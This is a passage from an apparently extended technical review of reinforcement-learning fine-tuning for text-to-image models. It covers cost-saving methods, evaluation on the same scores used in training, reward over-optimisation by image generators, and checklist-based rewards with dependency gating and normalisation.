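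### Reducing the cost

Reinforcement learning has to generate images throughout training, and much of the work since Flow-GRPO has tried to make this more efficient. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier in training and reached Flow-GRPO's final results in 34 per cent of the training steps, on average over GenEval, lettering and PickScore. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, AWM matched Flow-GRPO on the same three tests 8 to 24 times faster, and TempFlow-GRPO reached 97 per cent on GenEval with about a third fewer steps.

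Feng and colleagues estimate the final image's score at every generation step, instead of scoring only the finished image. They add a small module that predicts this score from the generator's internal features while the latent is still noisy and half-finished. The generator can then learn from each step separately. They report better preference scores than online reinforcement learning, with up to 33 times fewer GPU hours. But the module is trained to imitate existing preference models, so it also inherits their criteria for a good image.

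Choosing training prompts more carefully can also save compute. If a generator always succeeds or always fails on a prompt, its 24 images take as much compute as any others but provide almost no training signal. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) predicts which prompts will be useful before generating their images. After each round of training, it records how strongly each prompt's images changed the generator. A simple regression on the prompts' CLIP embeddings then predicts this effect for all 50,000 prompts in the pool. The system goes through prompts in random order and accepts promising ones more often, but never rules any out.

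They tested SPROUT with DGPO, a method that combines the two main approaches. Like Flow-GRPO, DGPO computes advantages within a group of images. Like Diffusion-DPO, it measures the generator's progress by its denoising errors:

S = average over the group of A(x) × (E₀(x) − E(x))

loss = −(1/β) log σ(βS)

S rises when the tuned network gets better at denoising above-average images and worse at below-average ones. The loss doesn't use the probability of a step, so the sampler doesn't have to be random.

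On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPROUT needed only 44 per cent as many training rounds as random prompt selection to reach the latter's final GenEval score. It also learned faster as measured by two composition benchmarks not used in training and four scorers not used for the reward. Hu and colleagues ran each method three times and report which differences might be due to chance. With twice as many prompts per round, or twice as many rounds, SPROUT still led on average, but its advantage on GenEval was no longer statistically clear. SPROUT seems to help most when training is limited, and there is little evidence that it improves how well a generator can eventually perform.

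### Testing on the score that was trained

All these methods learn by favouring some images over others, and most of the experiments measure success with something close to the training signal. *Arena-T2I Hard* criticises this practice in reinforcement learning for images, where researchers typically report scores from the same family they trained on, or results on benchmarks that test the same quality.

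Flow-GRPO was tested on GenEval with new prompts, but they came from the same templates as the training prompts, and the same kind of detector graded the images in both training and testing. In one of Zhang and Liu's examples, the prompt was "a purple bear", and both the original and the tuned generator drew a purple toy bear. The detector has a separate category for teddy bears, so it marked every image as wrong. A version trained without the KL penalty learned to draw bears that the detector recognised as bears, all in one pale style. Its score improved, though many users would have accepted the toy.

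Diffusion-DPO, ToPO and SAIL have a less obvious version of the problem. They train on choices from Pick-a-Pic and report PickScore, a model trained on the same choices. A rise in PickScore shows that the generator learned the preferences in that dataset, but not that it follows prompts better. SPROUT's extra benchmarks are a stronger check, although three of its four outside scorers are built on CLIP and may share CLIP's weaknesses.

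Few of these experiments asked people to judge how well images followed their prompts. Lee and colleagues' raters judged simple prompts about colours, counts and backgrounds, and ToPO's 16 participants compared images from SDXL, a 2023 model. Only Lee and colleagues asked people to compare a tuned generator with best-of-N selection. Nobody has repeated that comparison for Flow-GRPO's position prompts, where tuning should have its largest advantage.

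A gain in the training score can look much smaller to an outside judge. If PickScore's values follow the Bradley-Terry scale, Flow-GRPO's gain of 1.59 points implies that people would choose the tuned model's image about 83 per cent of the time. *Arena-T2I Hard* describes a separate run that trained the same generator on PickScore for 1,000 steps, using real users' prompts. A general vision-language model then compared images from before and after tuning on faithfulness, lettering and overall quality, and chose the tuned generator's image 52.2 per cent of the time.

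## When a higher score means worse prompt following

Prompt adherence can fall after tuning because of over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, or because the developers picked the wrong goal. In over-optimisation, the score rises but people wouldn't choose the new pictures. But if most people prefer a beautifully lit picture without the blue ball the prompt asked for, a generator that learns to leave out the ball is giving them what they chose, and the fault is in the goal. To distinguish the two, researchers have to measure adherence and also compare the images as a whole, using judges that played no part in the training.

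### Training on one score and watching the others

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images, on one score at a time. The scores came from the preference model HPSv2, an object detector called Grounding DINO, and a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. During each run, they also tracked scores that the run wasn't training on.

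Training the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on HPSv2 raised its HPSv2 score and a separate aesthetic score, but made composition and prompt matching worse. The pictures gained vivid backgrounds and saturated colours, while objects lost their shape and position. The scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model had nearly the opposite effect. Each run steadily raised the score it was trained on, but preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The generator ended up producing simple scenes built around the requested objects. This is probably because a detector finds a cube most easily when the cube is large and separate from other objects, so plain scenes score well.

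Every run also produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the runs consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward.

Hong and colleagues then tested the models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro.

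| Training score | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

Training with HPSv2 made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and slightly less consistent with their prompts. In the smaller model, though, it raised all three ratings, and consistency rose from 0.242 to 0.296. A weak generator may have so much room to improve that training with almost any sensible score helps. WISE is also an imperfect test of prompt following, because its prompts rely on world knowledge. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce a picture of mooncakes, even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

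### Flaws that the scorers miss

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out why every run produced malformed objects. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artefacts. The table shows how often each scorer ranked the clean image higher, with ties counting as half in the last column.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
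|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With this many pairs, HPSv2's 53 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. The detector and the prompt-matching model rarely scored the flawed image higher, but they gave both images the same score in about 70 per cent of pairs. If a bent racket and a straight one score the same, training on those scores won't favour the straight one.

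ArtifactReward is the scorer that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probabilities of the two answers:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to improve the question, without retraining the model. In each round, an automatic procedure collected images that the model got wrong with the current question, had a language model suggest better wordings, and kept the wordings that best predicted the labels. The final question mentions irregular lighting, odd placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The 80 per cent figure may be inflated, because the paper doesn't describe a test set separate from the images used to tune the question.

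Adding ArtifactReward to the training score mainly made pictures more realistic. In the larger Janus-Pro, it raised the HPSv2 run's realism from 0.475 to 0.661 and lowered its aesthetics from 0.653 to 0.582, partly because colours became less saturated. Consistency rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the untuned model's 0.434. Across five training set-ups and two model sizes, consistency improved in nine of the ten cases, each time by less than 0.03. ArtifactReward does not take the prompt as input, so although it can penalise a deformed cube, it cannot detect that a requested cube is missing.

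### Training on preference scores alone

*Arena-T2I Hard* measures the loss of prompt following more directly. It tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score higher on HPSv3, using 1,000 training steps and 10,000 prompts from Arena users. A vision-language model then looked at images generated from 1,000 other prompts and answered yes/no questions about each detail requested. The HPSv3 score rose by 33 per cent, while the share of "yes" answers fell by about 14 per cent.

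The two percentages aren't comparable because the zero point of HPSv3's scale is arbitrary. The fall in adherence is easier to interpret. If the generator originally got 70 out of 100 details right, it would now get about 60 right.

Adherence fell less in FLUX.1-dev, by 1.1 per cent after 1,250 steps of training on PickScore, while PickScore rose. Training FLUX.1-dev on adherence alone had the opposite effect, raising adherence by 6.8 per cent and lowering PickScore by 2.5 per cent.

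Gemini 3 Flash then compared tuned and untuned images as a whole. The table shows how often it chose the tuned generator's image.

| Training score | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 52.2% | 60.8% |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 50.7% |
| Four preference scores combined | 38.2% | 51.0% |

On Stable Diffusion, tuning with HPSv3 or with the combination of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward 2.0 did worse than no tuning, so it didn't just trade adherence for looks that the judge preferred. On FLUX.1-dev, the same scores did little harm, and PickScore clearly helped. *Arena-T2I Hard* doesn't explain the difference between the generators.

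A human study indirectly supports the result for Stable Diffusion. People preferred the model trained with the paper's own recipe, which adds a separate adherence score, to the untuned generator 55.9 per cent of the time, to the HPSv3 model 63.0 per cent and to the four-score model 70.2 per cent. If these votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the four-score model over the untuned one about 35 per cent of the time, close to the 38.2 per cent in Gemini's judgements. For HPSv3 the estimate is 43 per cent, a smaller deficit than in Gemini's judgements.

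Kao and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, with mixed results on two benchmarks of prompt following, UniGenBench++ and TIIF. On UniGenBench++'s short prompts, the overall score fell from 61.0 to 58.8 and the score for following a requested style from 87.6 to 81.2. On TIIF's short prompts, the overall score rose from 65.3 to 68.8, partly because the score for lettering rose from 45.7 to 62.0. Even the score for attributes such as colour fell on UniGenBench++ but rose on TIIF.

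Kao and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps and used different prompts, which may explain why they saw less damage than *Arena-T2I Hard* reported. The Kao and Hong papers and *Arena-T2I Hard* share several authors, and each proposes a new training score. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### Unrequested people, changed styles and missing subjects

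Kao and colleagues used a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

Liu and colleagues saw the same problem in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* when they tuned a generator on their own diffusion-based scorer. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes when the prompt didn't call for them. Its images also drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style. PickScore, which wasn't part of the reward, rose with the reward score early in training. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while the reward score levelled off or fluctuated.

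HPSv3 and Liu and colleagues' scorer have very different designs, but both were trained on HPDv3. The unrequested people may therefore reflect a preference in that dataset for pictures of people. This would fit the earlier finding that preference models give higher scores to attractive faces regardless of the caption.

Over-optimisation can also remove the subject of the picture. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied noise optimisation, which raises a single image's score by adjusting the random noise used to generate it, step by step, while leaving the generator unchanged. They gave an existing method, DNO, the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and had it maximise an aesthetic score. The result scored highly but didn't show a fly. When they rewarded darkness instead, DNO produced an almost black picture in which the requested white cat had disappeared.

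These tests are deliberately harsh, because neither score takes the prompt into account. An aesthetic score, for example, doesn't measure whether the fly is in the image. The examples still show how little the generator's own training does to keep an image faithful to the prompt when the image is strongly optimized for something else.

### Why the score and the prompt come apart

This happens partly because a single score combines prompt adherence with visual quality, so better lighting can offset a missing object. Scorers can also miss errors, as when the detector failed to distinguish malformed rackets from well-formed ones.

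Optimisation also favours images that the scorer overrates. As the generator makes more of them, its output becomes less like the images people judged, and the scores become less reliable. Zhai and colleagues measured this drift as the distance between a method's images and 900 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for their own method, which limits drift.

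Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, add that prompts have different ceilings. Suppose the best sensible picture of the cubes could score 2 and the best portrait could score 4. Pushing both towards 4 would leave the cube picture with nowhere to go except through changes that please the scorer but spoil the picture, such as an added person. They write the usual loss as

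loss = C − weighted sum of the scores

where C is one target for all prompts, and argue that this shared target causes over-optimisation. The formula supports only part of that argument. C is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, and changing it for each prompt would make no difference. The real problem is that this loss never stops asking for more, even when a prompt has reached its ceiling.

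Ba and colleagues also blame scorers that predict human choices poorly. On two preference datasets, the CLIP score predicted 60 per cent of choices, an HPS model 73 per cent, and the team's own scorer, ICT, 88 per cent. But one of those datasets was also the team's own, and ICT did worse than PickScore in the team's earlier test on choices that people had actually made. An accurate scorer can still damage an image model. HPSv3 predicts preferences better than ImageReward on most tests, but it damaged Stable Diffusion.

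### How far the remedies help

Liu and colleagues found that three measures made training more stable and delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it: a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model, limits on the size of each update, and continued training on ordinary images. Kao and colleagues used a KL penalty with β at 0.01, and the person still appeared beside the snowball.

What the penalty measures also matters. DNO already penalises unusual noise, but Zhai and colleagues show that a tiny change in the noise can produce a completely different picture. Their method, MIRA, tries to limit the change in the images themselves:

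loss = −r(x, c) + β (S₀ − S)

At each denoising step, the network estimates which direction leads to more likely images. S adds up the squared lengths of these estimates over all the steps, weighted by the noise level, and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. The difference between S and S₀ approximates the KL divergence between the two sets of possible images, which would be too hard to compute. Its estimates can fall slightly below zero, which a true KL divergence never does.

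With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and simple animal prompts, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80.3 per cent of the time. With the stronger SDXL and more varied prompts, the figure was 55.75 per cent. A larger β improved the match with the prompt but lowered the score that MIRA was meant to raise. Best-of-50, which generates 50 images and keeps the one with the highest score, was nearly as good as MIRA. When both methods had the same computing time and the goal was a higher aesthetic score, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image 53 per cent of the time.

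*Early stopping.* Developers can stop training when quality starts to fall, as it did soon after step 1,200 in Hong and colleagues' HPSv2 run. To do this, they need a measure of quality that training hasn't already corrupted. Liu and colleagues detected problems late in training with PickScore, but it combines appearance and prompt adherence in one score, so it could keep rising while objects disappeared from the images. In the HPSv3 run from *Arena-T2I Hard*, adherence didn't improve before it declined, so stopping earlier would have reduced the decline but not produced a gain.

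Combining scores helps when they measure different things. HPSv2 with an object detector gave the larger Janus-Pro better consistency and aesthetics than either score alone, although Hong and colleagues still saw saturated colours and malformed objects. *Arena-T2I Hard* combined four scores, none of them dedicated to prompt adherence, and concludes that the mix amplified their shared bias towards attractive images.

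Changing how the scores are weighted doesn't necessarily fix this. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four scores, using four different sets of weights. Each time, the tuned model's HPS score was higher than the untuned model's on 80 to 86 per cent of prompts, but its CLIP score was higher on only 44 to 47 per cent. All four scores improved together on about 13 per cent of prompts, no more than with training on the best single score. Training a separate copy on each score and averaging the copies did slightly worse.

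*Limits for each prompt.* Ba and colleagues address this by estimating what is achievable for each prompt before training. They generate 50 images per prompt, score each one on every measure, and discard any image if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The remaining images form the prompt's Pareto frontier, and their scores become the targets. Optimal transport, a method for moving one set of points onto another over the shortest total distance, matches the generator's current scores to these targets, and training reduces the distance between them.

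GPT-4o checks for early signs of damage at fixed intervals. If it finds any, the system drops the scorer responsible and restores an earlier version of the generator. The remaining scorers can then set higher targets as better images appear.

This method improved all four scores on 17.1 per cent of prompts, compared with 13.7 per cent for the best of the usual approaches. Ten annotators preferred its images to the untuned generator's 76 per cent of the time, and to those from the alternative methods 61 to 80 per cent of the time. They considered adherence and appeal together, so the figures don't show which improved. CLIP is the only one of the four scores designed purely to measure the match with the prompt. The method's average CLIP score was higher than the untuned generator's, but it scored higher on just 43.6 per cent of prompts. The evidence that the method improved prompt following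 is therefore weak, even though people clearly preferred its images.

Other researchers change the scorer. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) keeps updating the scorer during training so that the generator can't keep exploiting a fixed weakness. When the scorer started from PickScore, the method's images won 70 per cent of quality comparisons with Flow-GRPO's, but PickScore training still tended to reduce image quality. *PAST* (2026) rewards the intermediate stages of denoising as well as the finished image, and describes over-optimisation in diffusion models as unresolved.

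Kao and colleagues replaced HPSv3 with their weighted list of written criteria, learned from human choices in HPDv3. Under the same training method, the generator's UniGenBench++ score for short prompts rose from 61.0 before tuning to 62.7 with the criteria, but fell to 58.8 with HPSv3. Its TIIF score reached 71.6 with the criteria and 68.8 with HPSv3. Both scorers drew on the same dataset, so bias in the human choices can't fully explain HPSv3's failures. Thirty people also picked the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They chose the criteria-trained generator's image 44.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

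## Training on itemised checks of the prompt

A checklist reward scores an image by the share of the prompt's details that it shows. A language model splits the prompt into yes/no questions, such as "Is there a ball?" and "Is the ball blue?" A vision-language model, called the judge, then answers the questions for each generated image, and the share of "yes" answers becomes the training score. None of these questions is about lighting, so beautiful lighting doesn't raise the score of an image that is missing the ball.

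Researchers first used such checklists to test generators. TIFA (Hu et al., 2023) turned each prompt into a list of questions. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG; Cho et al., 2023) also recorded which questions depend on others.

*Arena-T2I Hard* turned this kind of test into a reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 182,230 questions for 10,000 prompts from Arena users, about 18 per prompt. Its instructions were to cover every important detail, check one thing per question and add nothing that the prompt didn't mention or imply. The questions stay the same throughout training, so only the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, has to run for each new image.

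Other systems use different judges. *Lens* has GPT-4.1-mini give each image 1 or 0 on every criterion. In a version of *LatentUM* (2026), a model that can read and generate images answers multiple-choice questions about its own pictures. Its score depends on the probability it gives each correct option. This avoids the need for a separate judge, but a model that confuses left and right when drawing may make the same mistake when checking.

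### When one question depends on another

Suppose the prompt is "a red cube on a wooden table next to a blue ball", and the image shows the cube and the table but no ball. The judge makes one mistake, answering "yes" when asked whether the missing ball is blue.

| Question | Depends on | Judge's answer | Flat list | Gated list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cube? | – | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Is the cube red? | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
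| 3. Is there a table? | – | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Is the table wooden? | 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Is the cube on the table? | 1, 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Is there a ball? | – | No | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Is the ball blue? | 6 | Yes (wrong) | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Is the cube next to the ball? | 1, 6 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 6/8 | 5/8 |

The gated list uses dependency gating, which fails every question that depends on a failed one:

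y(q) = 0 if any question that q depends on has failed; otherwise 1 for "yes" and 0 for any other answer

score = sum of y(q) / number of questions

The difference matters because training compares images with each other. An image with a green ball in the right place scores 7/8 on either list. Its lead over the image with no ball is 1/8 on the flat list and 2/8 on the gated list, so gating doubles the reward here for drawing the ball at all.

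Gating also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes about objects on the score. One test prompt in *Arena-T2I Hard* described the Hindu god Vishnu under a peepal tree. When Gemini 3 Flash received the questions one at a time, it answered "yes" to questions about the tree, its green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it. When it received all the questions at once, it answered that there was no peepal tree, and the same image lost all three points.

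*WeGenBench* (2026), a test of finished generators, puts the same rule in the judge's instructions. If an object is absent or unrecognisable, the judge must fail every question about its colour, material, position or action.

### Putting two scores on one scale

A checklist covers only what the prompt states, so developers often add a preference score to keep the images attractive. The two scores may have very different ranges. Suppose a generator makes four images for one prompt, and a developer adds their scores:

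| Image | Checklist | Preference | Plain sum | Checklist, normalised | Preference, normalised | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.41 | −1.34 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 6 | 6.7 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 4.7 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | −1.41 | 1.34 | −0.07 |

Adding the raw scores ranks the fourth image first, although it follows the prompt worst. Preference scores vary by 6 points and checklist scores by only 0.4, so the checklist has almost no effect on the ranking. Normalising the two types of score separately gives them equal influence and ranks the second image first. That image follows the prompt fairly well and is more attractive than average.

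*Arena-T2I Hard* uses GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), a variant of group-relative policy optimisation that Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026. The advantage of image x is

A(x) = sum over scores k of w_k × (r_k(x) − μ_k) / σ_k

where r_k(x) is the image's score on measure k, μ_k and σ_k are the average and standard deviation of that score over the group, and w_k is a weight that the developer chooses. Doubling the checklist's weight in the example would put the first image ahead.

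However, separate normalisation doesn't always produce better adherence than a plain sum. *Arena-T2I Hard* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the checklist and PickScore with each method, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the results on 1,000 prompts. Gemini chose the images from separate normalisation 51.3 per cent of the time, too close to 50 to show a real difference. It rated the plain sum better at following the prompt, by 57.2 per cent to 42.8. The researchers extracted these adherence verdicts from Gemini's written reasoning with a keyword search, which failed to classify 30 to 40 per cent of them.

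A likely explanation is that PickScore varied less than the checklist, the reverse of the example above. Kao and colleagues found that PickScore's values differed very little between images during training. A plain sum would then have given the checklist more influence, and normalisation would have removed that extra influence.

Dividing by a group's standard deviation can also magnify noise. If all 24 images for a prompt get nearly the same checklist score, one wrong answer from the judge can count as much as a missing object does in another group. Ban and colleagues instead calculate the average and standard deviation over a batch of 1,152 images for 48 prompts, which should reduce this problem.

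### Results of the combined recipe

When *Arena-T2I Hard* trained FLUX.1-dev on the checklist and PickScore together for 1,250 steps, adherence rose by 10.5 per cent and PickScore by 3.5 per cent. Training on the checklist alone raised adherence by 6.8 per cent. The larger gain from combined training may be because better-formed objects are easier for the judge to recognise, or it may be chance. The evaluation used new prompts but the same two scores as training.

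A stricter test used 310 long and difficult prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge instead of Qwen. The table shows the share of details each version got right.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| HPSv3 | 28.1% | 46.8% |
| PickScore | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning on selected images | 35.1% | 49.2% |
| Checklist and PickScore | 40.5% | 52.9% |

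The combined recipe helped both generators most, although they still got about half or more of the details wrong. The fourth row shows a method based on DreamSync, which doesn't use reinforcement learning. It generates eight images per prompt, chooses the best one using the checklist and PickScore, and fine-tunes the generator on the chosen images as ordinary training data. On FLUX.1-dev, this produced more than half of the combined recipe's gain.

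People also preferred the tuned Stable Diffusion's images, choosing them in 64.1 per cent of 1,899 comparisons with six alternatives. One weak alternative, a version trained on ImageReward, raised this figure by losing 95.5 per cent of its comparisons. Without it, the figure falls to 60 per cent. The combined recipe won 56.2 per cent of 274 votes against the version trained on PickScore alone, close to its 55.9 per cent against the untuned model. Voters chose the better image overall, so the votes don't show how much of this lead came from following the prompt more closely.

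### Which parts of the recipe matter

*Arena-T2I Hard* also trained Stable Diffusion with four altered versions of the reward. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash favoured the standard recipe over each one. The adherence figures come from the same keyword search as before.

| Altered version | Standard recipe better overall | Standard recipe better at following the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No dependency gating | 54.2% | 52.5% |
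| The same 15 general questions for every prompt | 53.4% | 62.1% |
| Questions about adherence and looks, without PickScore | 51.7% | 39.7% |
| Flat list in the style of RubricRL, without PickScore | 53.0% | 45.2% |

Questions written for each prompt clearly improved adherence. General questions, such as whether the number of key objects matches the prompt, don't specify which objects the judge should count. Gating seems to have affected adherence less than the overall verdict, and its 52.5 per cent could be due to chance.

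The two versions without PickScore followed the prompt better than the standard recipe but lost overall. *Arena-T2I Hard* therefore describes its recipe as a compromise, not as the best way to maximise adherence. A developer who cares mainly about adherence might do better with questions alone. The paper labels the overall column as aesthetics, but its scores come from rating each pair on all criteria, so the table can't show exactly how much better the images looked.

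### Which methods still learn from human preferences?

A checklist reward doesn't need people to choose between images, so a gain from training on a checklist alone isn't evidence for preference modelling. Systems that use written criteria differ in how much they learn from people.

| Method | Criteria | What it learns from people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| *Arena-T2I Hard* | Questions written for each prompt | Nothing in the checklist, but PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic |
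| RubricRL | Ten criteria written for each prompt | Nothing |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 20 general rules | Which rules to keep and how much each counts, from 256 pairs |
| DyCoRM | Criteria for each prompt and pair of images | Both the criteria and the comparisons, from 23,378 pairs |

In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o4-mini to write criteria for each prompt several times, listing the aspects to cover in a different order each time. The model then chose the ten most important criteria from the combined list. It also scored each image 1 or 0 on each criterion, and the reward was the unweighted average. The criteria can cover how good an image looks as well as how closely it follows the prompt.

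This reward improved adherence more than the preference score HPSv2 did under the same training method. On GenEval, RubricRL raised Qwen-Image's score from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent and FLUX.1-dev's from 81.2 to 89.7 per cent, while HPSv2 lowered them to 79.4 and 80.2 per cent respectively. GenEval's checks are similar to many of RubricRL's criteria, so RubricRL has an advantage on this test. On DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 64.0 to 67.7 per cent with RubricRL and to 66.7 per cent with HPSv2.

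AutoRubric-T2I is still a preference model, because Kao and colleagues fit the weights of its rules to human choices. Its score is

r(x, c) = sum over rules j of w_j × p_j(x, c)

where p_j is the judge's probability that image x satisfies rule j for prompt c. A vision-language model proposes the rules, and a penalty in the fitting sets the weights of redundant ones to zero. Over ten rounds, the system finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, asks what the rules have missed, and adds new candidates. It keeps only rules with positive weights, so satisfying a rule never lowers an image's score.

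With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the learned rules matched human choices on 62.5 per cent of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, against 59.4 per cent when the same model compared the images directly. With the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, the rules added less than one percentage point. Because the weights predict overall choices, rules about appearance can still outweigh rules about prompt adherence if people chose images mainly for their looks.

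*DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the most human judgement. One annotator wrote five criteria for each prompt and pair of images, and others edited the list until three in a row wanted no further changes. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion and overall. The model first learns to write such criteria, then to predict which image people prefer on a given criterion.

On held-out pairs, DyCoRM predicted people's judgements on a single criterion 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 51.1 per cent for HPSv3. HPSv3 was at a disadvantage because the researchers could give it the criterion only by adding it to the prompt. Qian and colleagues used DyCoRM to choose among finished images, not to train a generator, so nobody knows whether its scores would hold up under optimisation.

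*RubricRM* writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt before scoring the images, and learned to do so from 31,800 text-to-image preference examples. *PromptEcho* (2026) instead takes its reward from a vision-language model, without human annotation. Its test of lettering gives a point only if every required character is correct, so a sign that reads "OPEN LAATE" instead of "OPEN LATE" would score 0, while Flow-GRPO's lettering reward would give it 0.89.

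### Judge errors and cost

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, one person answered 1,810 questions about 100 images, and Qwen3.5-27B agreed with 91.9 per cent of the answers. A judge that always answered "yes" would have scored about 70 per cent, because most of the details were present. At 91.9 per cent, the Qwen judge makes one or two mistakes on an image's list of 18 questions. If its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right for only 22 per cent of images.

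A judge's random mistakes mostly slow training down, and a mistake that affects every image for a prompt equally cancels out. Consistent leniency towards certain errors is more harmful, because the generator can learn to make them. Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash each detected 81 to 85 per cent of the details that were wrong or missing. Qwen3-VL-32B detected only 49 per cent, which would make it a poor judge for training even though its overall accuracy was about five points lower.

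Poor images are also harder for judges to check. Feng and colleagues saw o4-mini miscount intertwined bicycles and overlapping zebras. RubricRL raised the GenEval counting score from 46 to 61 per cent for a generator built on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, but the score stayed at 25 per cent for a weaker one built on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to grading errors. If so, checklist rewards may be least useful for generators that are worst at counting.

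The judge also takes a lot of computing power. *Arena-T2I Hard* typically ran it on 40 GPUs, while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took eight. Sending all the questions in one call reduces the computation without making the answers less accurate. AutoRubric-T2I needs 20 calls per image, and Kao and colleagues estimate this takes about 20 times as much computation as a preference model built on a vision-language model. But learning the rules took only two to four hours on four GPUs and needed far fewer human choices than an ordinary preference model.

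### Questions that miss the point

An image can pass every check and still not be what the user wanted. In a study by Feng and colleagues, ten people checked 1,000 criteria and found that 98.1 per cent fitted the prompt and fewer than 1 per cent contained invented requirements. The researchers didn't report whether the lists of criteria left out anything important.

*Arena-T2I Hard* gives indirect evidence that the choice of questions matters. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write a second set of questions for the 310 difficult prompts and used both sets to score images from 11 commercial systems. The two sets produced almost identical rankings of the systems when scores were averaged over all the prompts, but within a single prompt the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.67. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for training, which compares images made from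 the same prompt. Agreement may be lower still when all the images come from one generator.

Counting every question equally also ignores that some details matter more to the user than others. A prompt for a colouring-book page in Ban and colleagues' study produced 16 questions, and whether the page had a margin counted as much as whether it showed a mandala. Gating gives the mandala more influence because several other questions depend on it, but this reflects how many details the prompt mentions, not how much the user cares about them. Some questions are also matters of taste. A prompt for a "sophisticated" logo led to the question "Does the logo have a sophisticated appearance?", which brings the judge's own preferences into a score meant to measure adherence.

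### New ways to game the score

A checklist rewards a generator for including the requested things, so the generator can raise its score by making them as obvious as possible. One of Ban and colleagues' prompts asked for children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on the checklist and a preference score added a solid wooden horse to the table. The horse makes it easier to answer "yes" to a question about whether there are toys, but it spoils the idea of the picture.

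Ban and colleagues added constraint questions, which check for things that shouldn't be in the image. One asks whether the image is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't request. This question suits a prompt for a logo with "no background" but not "cat in red moccasins", where the user leaves the setting open. They therefore used a language model to classify each prompt by how strictly the user wanted it followed, and counted the constraint questions only for the strictest group, which made up 31 per cent of the training prompts.

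They tested each step by tuning FLUX.2-dev and having two models compare the results with those of the untuned version. The preference score came from their scorer trained on Arena votes.

| Training score | Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the tuned version | GPT-5.4 chose the tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist and preference | 58.9% | 55.7% |
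| With constraint questions for every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| With constraint questions for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |

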